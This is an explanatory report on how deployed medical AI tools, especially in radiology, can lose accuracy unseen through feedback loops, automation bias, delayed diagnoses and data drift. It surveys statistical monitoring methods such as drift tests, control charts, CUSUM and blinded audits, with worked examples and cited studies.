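A higher score prompts more treatment and therefore a lower observed risk, so h is a decreasing function. If a patient's untreated risk is 40% and treatment reduces it to 0.4 × (1 − score), the first score is 40%, the next three are 24%, 30% and 28%, and the scores eventually settle at about 29%. That figure is correct only while doctors keep acting on the score, and anyone who took it for the untreated risk would underestimate that risk.

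If doctors respond more abruptly, the scores may never settle. Suppose doctors treat only patients with scores above 20%, and treatment reduces some patients' risk from 40% to 5%. The first version scores these patients at 40%, so doctors treat them, and the next version scores them at 5%. Doctors then stop treating them, and the version after that scores them at 40% again, so they go untreated under every second version. Liley and colleagues proved that repeatedly replacing the model leads to this kind of oscillation whenever the response is steep enough. They propose, among other solutions, keeping a hold-out group of patients for whom nobody uses the score.

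### How large contamination bias may be

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), a preprint of a study published in a journal in 2023. They simulated models on records from two hospital systems. The key quantity was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that doctors follow and that prevent the outcome.

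For a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, an intervention rate of only 5% reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. Performance then roughly stabilized. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 60% without interventions, 48% at an intervention rate of 5% and 41% at a rate of 50%. Leaving out the treated patients, or recording the treatment as an extra input, did not restore specificity.

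The loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumes that neglect would kill 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classed as low-risk, which may explain part of the loss. If one patient in ten dies, neglect adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as an effective intervention rate of 5% prevents. The result may therefore reflect both contamination bias and the harm from misplaced trust.

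Vaid and colleagues also found that one model can contaminate another's training data. They simulated a model that warned of kidney injury, which often precedes death, and then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, the new model's specificity was 54%, compared with 63% for a model trained on unaffected records.

Estimates based on an actual deployment are smaller. In the conference poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, a system that predicts patient deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital. They used surveys and patient records to examine how clinicians responded to 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. An effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched the hospital's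 experience. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes accumulated.

Leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate reduced the effect. This removes patients whom the alert may have saved, but it also removes all the false alarms, so a model retrained this way could lose the examples that would teach it to give fewer of them.

### Which mechanism applies to image reading

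Most radiology tools detect something that is already present. If a tool flags a brain bleed and surgeons treat it successfully, the original scan still shows a bleed. Treatment therefore cannot make the label wrong, as long as the label describes the patient at the time of the scan.

Contamination bias can arise when labels come from later events. For example, a mammography tool might predict which women will develop breast cancer within five years. If preventive treatment reduces cancer among women with high scores, a model retrained on those outcomes will underestimate their risk. Follow-up images can cause the same problem for a detection tool. If antibiotics clear a pneumonia that the tool flagged, a hospital that uses a later radiograph as the reference standard might count the flag as a false positive.

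Error amplification is the more direct concern for detection tools, because their labels often come from reports written by radiologists who have seen the AI output. But the damage is easier to repair than in the intensive-care simulations, where the false prediction caused a death and nobody could later find out which patients would have survived. A falsely reported nodule doesn't change the patient's lung, and the hospital still has the image, so a radiologist who cannot see the AI output can reread it.

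Image-reading networks are far larger than logistic regression models, which could make them fit wrong labels faster. But manufacturers can keep their original training data and limit overfitting, and both precautions slowed error amplification in the simulations. It is unknown which effect is stronger in practice.

### Evidence from radiology

No published study appears to have demonstrated error amplification in a radiology tool. The evidence consists of studies in which readers accept wrong output, simulations on other kinds of data, and systems in which the full loop could occur. The workflow Dikici and colleagues proposed is one such system, because it would retrain the model on annotations radiologists make by editing the AI's own marks.

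Purkayastha et al. (2023), in *A general-purpose AI assistant embedded in an open-source radiology information system*, built a service that runs and trains models within radiologists' usual workflow. They suggest that researchers could use it to evaluate personalized models, each trained on one radiologist's annotations. Such a model might learn the errors its user tends to accept, because its training data would include no colleagues' labels to counter them. Purkayastha et al. also mention that a hospital could hide the output for normal examinations while the model kept running. The radiologist would then have no marks to follow, but anyone who knew the rule could infer from the missing output that the model had found nothing.

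The Moscow mammography project is a partial counterexample. The tool improved even though its developer received agree-or-disagree clicks from radiologists who could see the AI output. According to Vasilev and colleagues, the developer also updated the model when test results were unsatisfactory, and any change to its architecture required a new test of diagnostic accuracy. Feedback from radiologists who have seen the AI output therefore doesn't necessarily make a tool worse, at least when independent labels also guide the updates.

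A recent experiment shows how faulty labels can hide a model's errors. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee radiographs for osteoarthritis, with and without AI. The model was trained on labels from a public image collection, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from the same collection. By this measure, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

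A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI output. They considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The panel found osteoarthritis in five knees that the collection listed as normal, but changed no labels from osteoarthritis to normal. Students who agreed with the AI that one of those five knees was normal had been marked correct, though they may have been wrong.

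The panel's judgement is not a firm standard either, since its members often disagreed and tended to give higher grades than those in the collection. Baltay and colleagues accept that this difference in strictness could explain the reversed labels. They did not retrain the model on the students' answers, so the experiment covers only part of the loop.

A screening trial that randomly assigned women to have their scans read with or without AI could provide the data for a full test of error amplification. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the reports from each group, then compare the copies on women with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. If error amplification occurs, the copy trained on AI-supported reports should repeat more of the original tool's mistakes.

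## Why a decline in performance can go unseen

Hospitals often check an AI tool against the same reports that could spoil its training data. *Silent degradation* is a fall in performance that routine measures do not show. The tool keeps producing scores and marks, and the monthly figures look normal. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) similarly describes models that keep making predictions after their inputs and outputs no longer match their clinical meaning.

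A tool that fails outright produces no output. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report on 17 AI tools developed at the Mayo Clinic. They call a crashed run a technical failure. A run that finishes but gives a poor result, such as an outline around the wrong region, is an algorithmic failure. Software alerts them to crashes, but they need people to notice the bad outlines.

Data can also drift without doing harm. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing versions, settings and dose levels varied across 498 UK systems. It did not measure AI performance, and some of these differences may not affect a given tool. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), tells users to expect locked models to decline over time. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which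 concerns microscope images, calls decline a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

If a monthly report shows sensitivity falling and the department carries on as before, the decline has been seen. The fault lies with management, and better measurement would not help. Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, therefore calls for rules on when to stop using a tool and for someone to be responsible for monitoring.

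### Checking the tool against its own readers

If a radiologist always agrees with the tool, the hospital records a positive label for every image the tool flags and a negative label for every image it doesn't. Measured against these labels, the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, and they would be 100% even if it flagged images at random.

Real readers disagree with the tool sometimes, so the distortion is smaller. Measured against recorded labels, a tool's sensitivity is

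apparent sensitivity = accepted flags / (accepted flags + missed findings that readers add)

When a reader accepts a false flag, this figure rises because the flag counts as a success for the tool. Findings that both the tool and the reader miss are not counted. The table applies the formula to a month at the example hospital, assuming that readers accept every true flag.

| | Attentive readers | Inattentive readers | Inattentive readers, worse tool |
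|---|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| True flags accepted | 450 of 450 | 450 of 450 | 400 of 400 |
| False flags accepted | 190 of 950 | 475 of 950 | 475 of 950 |
| Missed findings added | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 95.5% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Agreement on all images | 92.10% | 95.15% | 95.05% |
| Patients with the finding recorded as normal | 20 | 40 | 80 |

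With attentive readers, the tool's apparent sensitivity is 640 of 670, or 95.5%. With inattentive readers, it is 925 of 935, or 98.9%. If the tool's true sensitivity then falls to 80%, its apparent sensitivity with inattentive readers is still 875 of 895, or 97.8%. The worse tool with inattentive readers therefore appears more sensitive than the original tool with attentive readers, even though four times as many patients with the finding receive a normal report.

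Attentive readers would make the decline easier to see. If they found 60 of the 100 cases the worse tool misses, the tool's apparent sensitivity would drop from 95.5% to 90.8%. With inattentive readers, it drops by only about one percentage point. The agreement rate is even less useful. It depends mostly on the thousands of clear images nobody disputes, so it falls by only a tenth of a percentage point when the number of patients the tool misses doubles.

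If readers become less attentive while the tool gets worse, the hospital's measured sensitivity will rise from 95.5% to 97.8%. Such a change in readers is plausible. Radiologists using the lung-clot tool described earlier rejected far fewer of its positive results by the second year, although their growing trust may have been justified.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that comparing AI results with radiology reports was fairly common because it is relatively simple. Ten participants did not monitor their AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Vasilev and colleagues report that 33 users in the Moscow mammography project gave 8,406 responses and agreed with the tool in 79.2% of them. That figure alone cannot show whether the tool was right, but the project also had independently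 labelled test sets, which most hospitals lack.

### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

A hospital can overestimate an AI tool's sensitivity if it counts only the cancers its readers found, even if those readers had not seen the AI output. Kelly and colleagues calculated that Google's mammography tool had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the screening visit, but 54.1% when they counted every cancer found within 39 months. The tool had flagged about 800 of the 876 cancers found at screening, but only a quarter of the 1,125 found later. Some of those later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so the lower figure is an imperfect measure of what the tool should have caught. A programme could calculate the higher figure within months but would have to wait more than three years for the lower one.

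Other outcomes arrive sooner. In the four systems that Kopanitsa studied, the shortest typical delay was one to three days, for transfers to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for confirmed diagnoses in specialist clinics. Neither of the systems with these delays reads images. Some outcomes never arrive, because the patient moves away or another hospital makes the diagnosis.

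While they wait, screening programmes can track how many women the tool recalls. This shows when a tool flags too many women, but it is a poor guide to missed cancers. In the London trial by Kelly and colleagues, about 0.8% of women had a cancer found at screening. If a tool that usually detected these cancers began to miss half of them, its recall rate would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points, which normal weekly variation could easily hide.

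### Rare diseases and reassuring averages

When a disease is rare, chance can hide a decline even if every diagnosis is correct and prompt. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. The two London screening services found 73 in about two months, so together they would need four to six months to find that many. They would need about four years to get an equally precise figure for a group that makes up a tenth of the women.

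An overall sensitivity figure can also hide a serious problem on one machine. In the Swiss programme studied by Blum and colleagues, the tool's overall sensitivity with a single threshold was 83.8%. It reached 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines, but the tool missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. The Philips machine produced a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the tool failed to flag. The tool flagged only 5.0% of Philips mammograms, compared with 23.5% of Siemens ones, so radiologists reading Philips images would have had few false alarms to complain about.

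A machine's effect on the average also depends on how often the hospital uses it. In the UK study, the tool recalled far more of the women imaged on the newer Hologic model, but they were only 4% of the total, so they raised the overall recall rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A new scanner usually starts with a small share of a hospital's examinations, so problems with it may have little effect on the average at first.

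### A steady AUC

A steady AUC can also hide a decline, as it did in the intensive-care simulations described earlier. Suppose a software update lowers every score and so reduces sensitivity at the example hospital from 90% to 80%. With the bell curves assumed earlier, the AUC stays at about 0.965 while the number of missed patients doubles to 100. False flags fall from 950 to about 400, so the radiologists may well welcome the change.

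Two of Kopanitsa's systems, which use patient records rather than images, show a related pattern. One predicts deterioration on hospital wards and the other predicts sepsis. In the first six months after launch, the AUC of each fell by only 0.01, but the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in one and from 0.99 to 0.86 in the other, so their predicted risks had become too extreme.

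Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally deteriorates before ranking does. The one system based on imaging, which uses measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days, fits this pattern less well. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months and to 0.79 afterwards, while its calibration slope fell from 1.03 to 0.95 and then to 0.89. The early change in slope could be due to chance, so a hospital that watched only calibration might have noticed the decline later than one that watched the AUC.

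### Why few problems get reported

According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), hospitals often rely on informal feedback from users, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) expect adverse event reports to be insufficient because few people report problems with medical devices. They add that if AI reported normal X-rays on its own, hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits, which depend on a radiologist having read the image.

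Missed findings are especially unlikely to lead to a report. Someone has to discover the disease, look back at the earlier image, find out that the AI had also missed it and decide that the software contributed to the error. Suppose one in ten of the findings that both the tool and the reader miss comes to light, and staff report one in ten of those. If the number of findings that both miss doubles from 40 to 80 a month, the hospital will receive about ten reports a year instead of five. Nobody could tell from so few reports whether the tool had become worse or the staff had become more willing to report.

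People are more likely to report a problem that interrupts their work. According to Cook and colleagues, before the Mayo Clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often told the team when AI results were missing, because they had to wait for them before finishing their reports. An AI result that wrongly shows no abnormality doesn't cause this delay.

The manufacturer may not notice a decline either unless hospitals share biopsy results and later diagnoses. Hospitals, in turn, may know little about how the manufacturer trained the model. Blum and colleagues cite an executive of iCAD, which makes the tool used in the Swiss study, who said the tool's roughly 6 million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Because iCAD had published no detailed breakdown, a hospital with a Philips machine had little warning that the tool might work less well on its images.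 iCAD would have needed local cancer diagnoses to learn how many cancers the tool was missing there.

### Documented cases

Published accounts from radiology mostly describe missing output rather than a hidden loss of accuracy. This could mean that hidden losses are rare, or that hospitals seldom discover them.

At Emory University, a server change altered how images were routed, and some AI tools stopped analysing studies. Patricia Balthazar, who directs quality and safety in radiology there, described the incident in Radiology Business' *What makes AI a friend, foe or time thief in radiology?* (2026). The article does not report how long the interruption lasted or how staff discovered it.

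An outright failure of this kind can be hard to notice if a tool normally displays nothing when it finds nothing, because a radiologist cannot tell an image in which the tool found nothing from one that never reached it. If a tenth of the images at the example hospital stopped reaching its tool, the tool would flag 405 of the 500 patients with the finding instead of 450. Sensitivity across all patients would fall from 90% to 81%, but a check limited to the images the tool processed would still show 90%.

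At the Mayo Clinic, weekly runs of two tools dropped to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres on MRI scans, stopped after someone changed an image-series description that the routing software relied on. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped after changes to the computer systems. Cook and colleagues noticed both stoppages through a weekly email of run counts and separate charts for each tool. They do not say how long each tool was idle, but a weekly count should reveal a complete stop fairly quickly. These two tools each averaged only about 30 runs a week, out of more than 10,000 for all 17 tools, so the total alone would not have revealed either stoppage.

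A third Mayo problem took much longer to explain. A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often through much of 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%, which hid the trend. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The annual review traced many of them to new photon-counting CT scanners, and then to the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce. Without the tool's outline, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19.

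The London trial is closer to silent degradation, because the tool kept producing results while it flagged too many women for recall. Kelly and colleagues noticed this after about two weeks because they had planned to review recall rates. They wanted the tool's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The tool was running in the background, so its errors did not affect any woman's care.

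The longest declines covered in this report occurred in the four systems Kopanitsa studied, which a single healthcare organization used for 18 to 24 months without changing the models or their thresholds. Only one of the systems uses imaging data. A retrospective analysis revealed the declines but does not establish whether staff had noticed anything at the time. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that were retrained or given new thresholds during the study, so these cases cannot show how often hospitals notice a decline and correct it.

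## Methods for detecting degradation

Methods for detecting degradation differ mainly in the evidence they need. The easiest to carry out use only the images and the AI's output. Others compare that output with radiologists' recorded diagnoses, and the hardest to carry out rely on diagnoses that the AI could not have influenced.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should run monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found plans for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. They also want separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. In the first, the null hypothesis is that old and new data come from the same distribution. The second compares a performance measure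 M, such as sensitivity, before deployment (M₀) and after it (M₁):

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

τ is the largest fall in performance that the hospital will tolerate. A hospital can test its images for change without any diagnoses, but it needs true diagnoses to test the AI's performance.

### Tests on images and scores

A drift test compares recent images with a reference set from a period when the hospital knew how well the tool worked. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, built one for chest radiographs. Their software uses details such as the patient's age and the X-ray view, a compressed description of each image from a second network, and the tool's own scores. For numerical values, it calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

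D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 60% of the reference images but only 45% of the new ones score below 3%, D is at least 0.15. For categories such as sex, the software uses a chi-square test. It then standardizes the results, weights them, and combines them into one number.

In simulated drifts on public data, this number closely tracked the tool's AUC. Soin and colleagues assumed that the relation between image and disease does not change, so their method is not designed to detect a change in diagnostic criteria.

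In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a successor, MMC+, on 90,581 chest radiographs taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. MMC+ measures the size of the difference between two distributions rather than its statistical significance. With 10,000 images in each group, a D of 0.02 is significant, so a significance test would raise alarms about trivial differences.

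The software compared images from each 30-day window with those from the last three months of 2019. It raised no alarm before Massachusetts declared its COVID-19 emergency on March 10, 2020. The alarm began about four weeks later, delayed partly by the older images still in each window, and stayed on until the data ended in mid-2021. An alarm that is already on cannot alert anyone to a further change, so a hospital would have to choose a new reference period.

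The alarm did not reliably show how the tool's accuracy had changed. For enlarged hearts, the AUC was within its usual range in 71% of windows below the alarm threshold but only 5% of those above it, because performance had dropped. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10% because performance had improved. For pneumothorax, the AUC never left its usual range. Merkow and colleagues call a high value "a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts". Even the sensitivity is uncertain, because the 713 windows overlap and all the drift came from one pandemic. In addition, a language model extracted the diagnoses from radiology reports, so some of the apparent change in accuracy may reflect how radiologists wrote them during the pandemic.

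An Ontario study gives a clearer example of data drift with little change in average performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest radiographs from a three-site hospital system. When COVID-19 arrived, their drift test detected the change after a delay, but the tool's average AUC across 14 findings barely changed. The average may have hidden some harm. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average performance measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual findings varied more.

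Drift tests also need many images. Kore and colleagues gradually increased the proportion of men in the new data. With 500 images, the test never reached significance, and with 4,000 it did so only after a 40% increase. The example hospital takes 4,000 chest radiographs in 12 days, but a small clinic might need months. The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons the researchers could not explain. With 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65.

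Sudden, large changes are easier to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports detecting a switch from adult to child radiographs in a simulated stream of 100 images a day. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a change of X-ray equipment manufacturer, and the tool's AUC also fell. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to check the tool's accuracy, although the alarm does not measure accuracy itself.

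### Image changes that leave the score alone

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed why an alarm need not mean harm. The last layer of a typical network multiplies the image features h by a set of weights W and adds constants b. If the features change by an amount δ for which Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

and every score stays the same. The two chest radiograph networks they tested had 1,024 features each, and features could change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. They made six such changes. A monitor that tracked image features raised an alarm for all six, while one that tracked the networks' raw scores raised none.

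They then altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the score monitor in 52%. The average change in the networks' probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, which partly reflects calibration, whereas a measure based on image features best predicted a lower AUC. A hospital that uses scores as probabilities may therefore need a different monitor from one that uses them to rank cases.

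The networks were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the image changes were artificial. But two better networks gave the same result when the features changed without affecting the scores. Badea and colleagues also found that the monitoring calculations took only a few milliseconds per 200 images, once the network had processed them. The main burden of a drift test is likely to be the staff time spent investigating alarms.

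A monitor can also look for unusual individual images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a monitoring platform on stored chest radiographs at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK. At the one site with usable data, the software classed 78 of 898 images as outliers, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. Finding these images could help a department improve its imaging, but the number of outliers does not measure drift, because the researchers set the limit near the 90th percentile of the same images. A limit set this way would class almost a tenth of any collection as outliers.

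### Control charts for the flag rate

A control chart tracks a rate over time and marks the limits of ordinary chance variation. The example hospital expects flags on 14% of its 10,000 monthly images. With limits three standard deviations above and below the average, the number of flags in a normal month is

10,000 × 0.14 ± 3 × √(10,000 × 0.14 × 0.86)

or between 1,296 and 1,504. An update that lowered every score, as in the earlier example, would reduce the flags from 1,400 to about 800, and the hospital would notice within days.

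Like the recall rate in mammography, the flag rate is a poor guide to missed patients. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% while false flags stay at 950, the monthly total falls only from 1,400 to 1,350, well within the chart's limits. Detecting this fall in the flag rate, from 14% to 13.5%, with 80% power takes about 30,000 images, or three months of data. If prevalence also rose from 5% to 5.7%, the total would return to 1,400 and the chart would show no change.

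A cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from one image to the next. For each image, the software estimates the probability p of a flag and updates a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the tool flags the image

W_t = −ln(1 − p + Rp) if it does not

R is the factor by which the odds of a flag change in the shift the chart is meant to detect. With p at 14% and R at 2, each flag adds 0.56 to S and each unflagged image subtracts 0.13. At the normal flag rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and S stays near zero. If the odds double, S rises by an average of 0.04 per image until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm.

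FAMOS uses a risk-adjusted CUSUM, in which p depends on the patient's age and sex, so that an influx of older patients does not cause a false alarm. Its charts are designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. The researchers simulated 5,000 runs for each chart to find a limit with about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

When the researchers monitored two commercial tools, they found four signals. One tool flagged upper-lung opacities more often than expected, and two findings in the aorta less often. The other flagged masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for running many charts, and a set of 40 charts would produce about two false alarms on average. A twofold change in odds is also much larger than the change in the example above, where the tool misses twice as many patients but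 the odds of a flag fall by only 4%.

### Agreement with other networks

A hospital can also compare the tool with other AI models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to detect brain bleeds and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared tool whose workings they could not inspect. A radiologist can have more confidence in the tool's result when more of the networks agree with it. The table shows the results on 2,919 head CT scans.

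| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one of the five networks disagreed with the tool on 454 of its 592 errors (77%). But the tool missed 532 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of them. The shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. In such cases, the system would make a radiologist more confident in a wrong result.

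To limit false alarms, Fang and colleagues would warn the radiologist about a negative result only if all five networks disagreed with it. They estimate that at a prevalence of 5%, these warnings would correct about 0.4% of negative results and cause unnecessary second looks at 1.4%. They consider this a poor trade, but many hospitals might accept three or four unnecessary second looks for each additional bleed found. The estimate assumes that radiologists always correct the error once warned.

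Fang and colleagues suggest detecting drift by tracking agreement between the tool and the other networks over time, but they have not tested this. A drop would show that the tool or the other networks had begun to behave differently, but agreement would not drop if a new scanner made them all miss the same bleeds. The method also needs labelled scans for every finding it covers. The five networks were trained on 18,370 scans, although the benefit of more data levelled off at about 10,000.

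### Overrides and reports

Hospitals can count how often radiologists override the tool, or compare its output with their signed reports. Both methods are cheap and can quickly reveal a rise in obvious errors, such as false flags caused by a new scanner. But automation bias affects both, because radiologists have usually seen the AI output before making their decision. Comparing the overrides with the reports doesn't remove this bias, since both record the same person's judgement.

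Override rates can also change when the tool stays the same. In the FAMOS study, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI output for 18 chest radiographs in each of ten sessions. Acceptance stayed at about 72% at one site. At the other, the fitted trend rose from 71% to 83%, although the tools had not changed and the researchers had chosen the cases at random. The readers had probably become more willing to accept the output, but the study had no reference standard, so it cannot show whether this was automation bias or justified trust. The evidence for the trend is modest, because no individual reader's record crossed the control limits.

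A hospital that compares the tool's output with radiologists' reports must first extract a diagnosis from each report, and hospitals increasingly use a language model for this. Even a small error rate matters when a finding is rare. In the earlier example, radiologists add 30 findings that the tool missed and report the other 8,570 unflagged images as normal. If a language model misreads 1% of all reports, it will wrongly record a finding in about 86 of these normal ones. Three-quarters of the tool's apparent misses will then be extraction errors, and its measured sensitivity will be 80%, compared with 94% if extraction were correct.

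A new version of the language model could therefore look like a change in the radiology tool. A person can remove most of these errors by checking the 115 or so reports that seem to show a miss. Kore and colleagues add that drift in the patient population can also affect automatic labels if clinicians describe some groups of patients differently.

The ACR's Assess-AI registry collects AI results and information from radiologists' reports at many facilities. Such a registry can help a hospital find a local problem, because if radiologists' agreement with a tool falls there but not at other hospitals that use it, the cause is probably local. But comparing hospitals will not reveal errors that radiologists everywhere tend to accept.

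### Re-reading unflagged images

Nash and colleagues suggest that if AI reports normal chest X-rays on its own, radiologists should read a random selection of them. Any hospital can do the same with its unflagged images, as long as the auditor sees neither the AI output nor the original report. Such an audit can reveal findings that both the tool and the first radiologist missed.

These audits need many images because misses are rare. At the example hospital, 50 of 8,600 unflagged images (0.58%) show the finding. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the number becomes 100 of 8,650 (1.16%). The number of reads needed to detect an increase from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

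n = (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so n is about 1,400. The auditor would expect to find about 8 misses if sensitivity had not changed and 16 if it had fallen.

Because misses come in whole numbers, the hospital cannot match these error rates exactly. If it raises an alarm at 14 or more misses, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of audits and detect the decline in 74%. Lowering the threshold to 13 raises these figures to 7% and 82%.

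At two minutes per image, 1,400 reads would take about 47 hours. At 80 reads a month, the larger of the two monthly samples in the Moscow mammography project, an expert would need a year and a half. A much smaller audit would falsely reassure the hospital. With 100 reads and an alarm at three misses, the hospital would detect the decline only 11% of the time.

A test whose null hypothesis is acceptable performance cannot demonstrate that performance has been sustained, because a small audit will usually find too little evidence to reject that hypothesis. Dolin and colleagues describe their performance test, which has this form, as particularly useful for that purpose. A hospital that wants to demonstrate sustained performance should instead use a doubled miss rate as the null hypothesis and check whether the audit data reject it. The table gives the number of reads needed for this and other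 designs, all with a 5% error rate and 80% power.

| Purpose or complication | Blinded reads |
|---|---|
| Detect a doubling of misses from a known baseline | 1,400 |
| Show that misses have not doubled | 1,740 |
| Detect a doubling when the auditor overlooks a fifth of the findings | 1,750 |
| Detect a doubling when the auditor wrongly reports a finding in 1% of clear images | 3,300 |
| Detect a doubling when the baseline is unknown | 3,200 before and 3,200 after |

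The first two rows assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. An auditor's false positives do more damage than oversights because most images are clear. If the auditor wrongly reports a finding in 1% of clear images, the resulting false misses will outnumber the real misses at baseline. The hospital can reduce these errors by having a second expert, who also cannot see the AI output, check every apparent miss.

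Flagged images need a separate audit, but it can be much smaller because errors among them are common. Detecting a fall in positive predictive value from 32% to 25% takes about 250 reads.

### Enriched samples and pooled audits

A hospital can reduce the workload by auditing images where a miss is more likely, such as those that score just below the threshold. With the bell curves assumed earlier, the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged images contains about 27 of the 50 missed patients. If the scores of patients with the finding fall until sensitivity is 80%, this tenth contains about 45 of the 100 missed patients. The miss rate in this tenth rises from 3.1% to 5.3%, and detecting that rise takes about 470 reads instead of 1,400.

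Like active learning, however, this approach leaves out findings with very low scores. The hospital could instead read half of the highest-scoring tenth and one in 20 of the rest, about 820 images in all. To estimate the total, it would count each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as 20:

estimated misses = 2a + 20b

This estimate is correct on average, but a single extra miss in the low-scoring group raises it by 20.

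Some tools, including the one Fang and colleagues monitored, give only a yes-or-no answer. For these tools, a hospital could use disagreement with other networks to choose which images to check. Among the scans the tool classified as negative, 37% contained a bleed if at least one of the five networks disagreed, compared with 12% if all agreed. Bleeds were unusually common in this collection, so both figures would be lower in routine work.

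Hospitals that use the same tool can also pool their audits. If ten hospitals each read 140 images, together they have the 1,400 needed to detect a decline that affects them all, such as one caused by a faulty software update. A decline at only one of them would raise the pooled miss rate from 0.58% to 0.64%. The group would then raise an alarm in about 7% of audits, compared with 4% when nothing was wrong. Detecting a problem at one hospital, such as a faulty scanner, therefore requires a local audit.

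### Biopsies and disease registries

Biopsies and later diagnoses can reveal disease that no radiologist saw on the original image. To use them, a hospital has to store each AI score with the image and the software version, then match its patients to pathology records or a disease registry after a fixed period. For each patient diagnosed later, an expert has to check whether the disease was visible on the original image. Biopsy results alone are a biased sample, because doctors seldom order a biopsy unless someone suspects disease.

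Suppose the tool and attentive readers at the example hospital both miss the same 20 patients each month, and half of them appear in a registry within a year. If the tool's sensitivity falls to 80% and the readers remain equally attentive, the tool and the readers both miss 40 patients, and about 20 appear in the registry instead of 10. With an alarm set at 16 registry cases, the hospital would detect the decline in 84% of months, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. This method needs far fewer expert reads than a random audit, but the hospital learns of the decline a year late.

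### Choosing when to audit

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for changes in the data first and testing performance only if the data have changed. Kore and colleagues likewise suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money, but the test for data changes can miss a harmful change if there are few images or the change affects only a rare finding. A hospital that relies on alarms alone would then never test performance. A small random audit every month protects against this if the hospital combines the results over time instead of judging each month separately.

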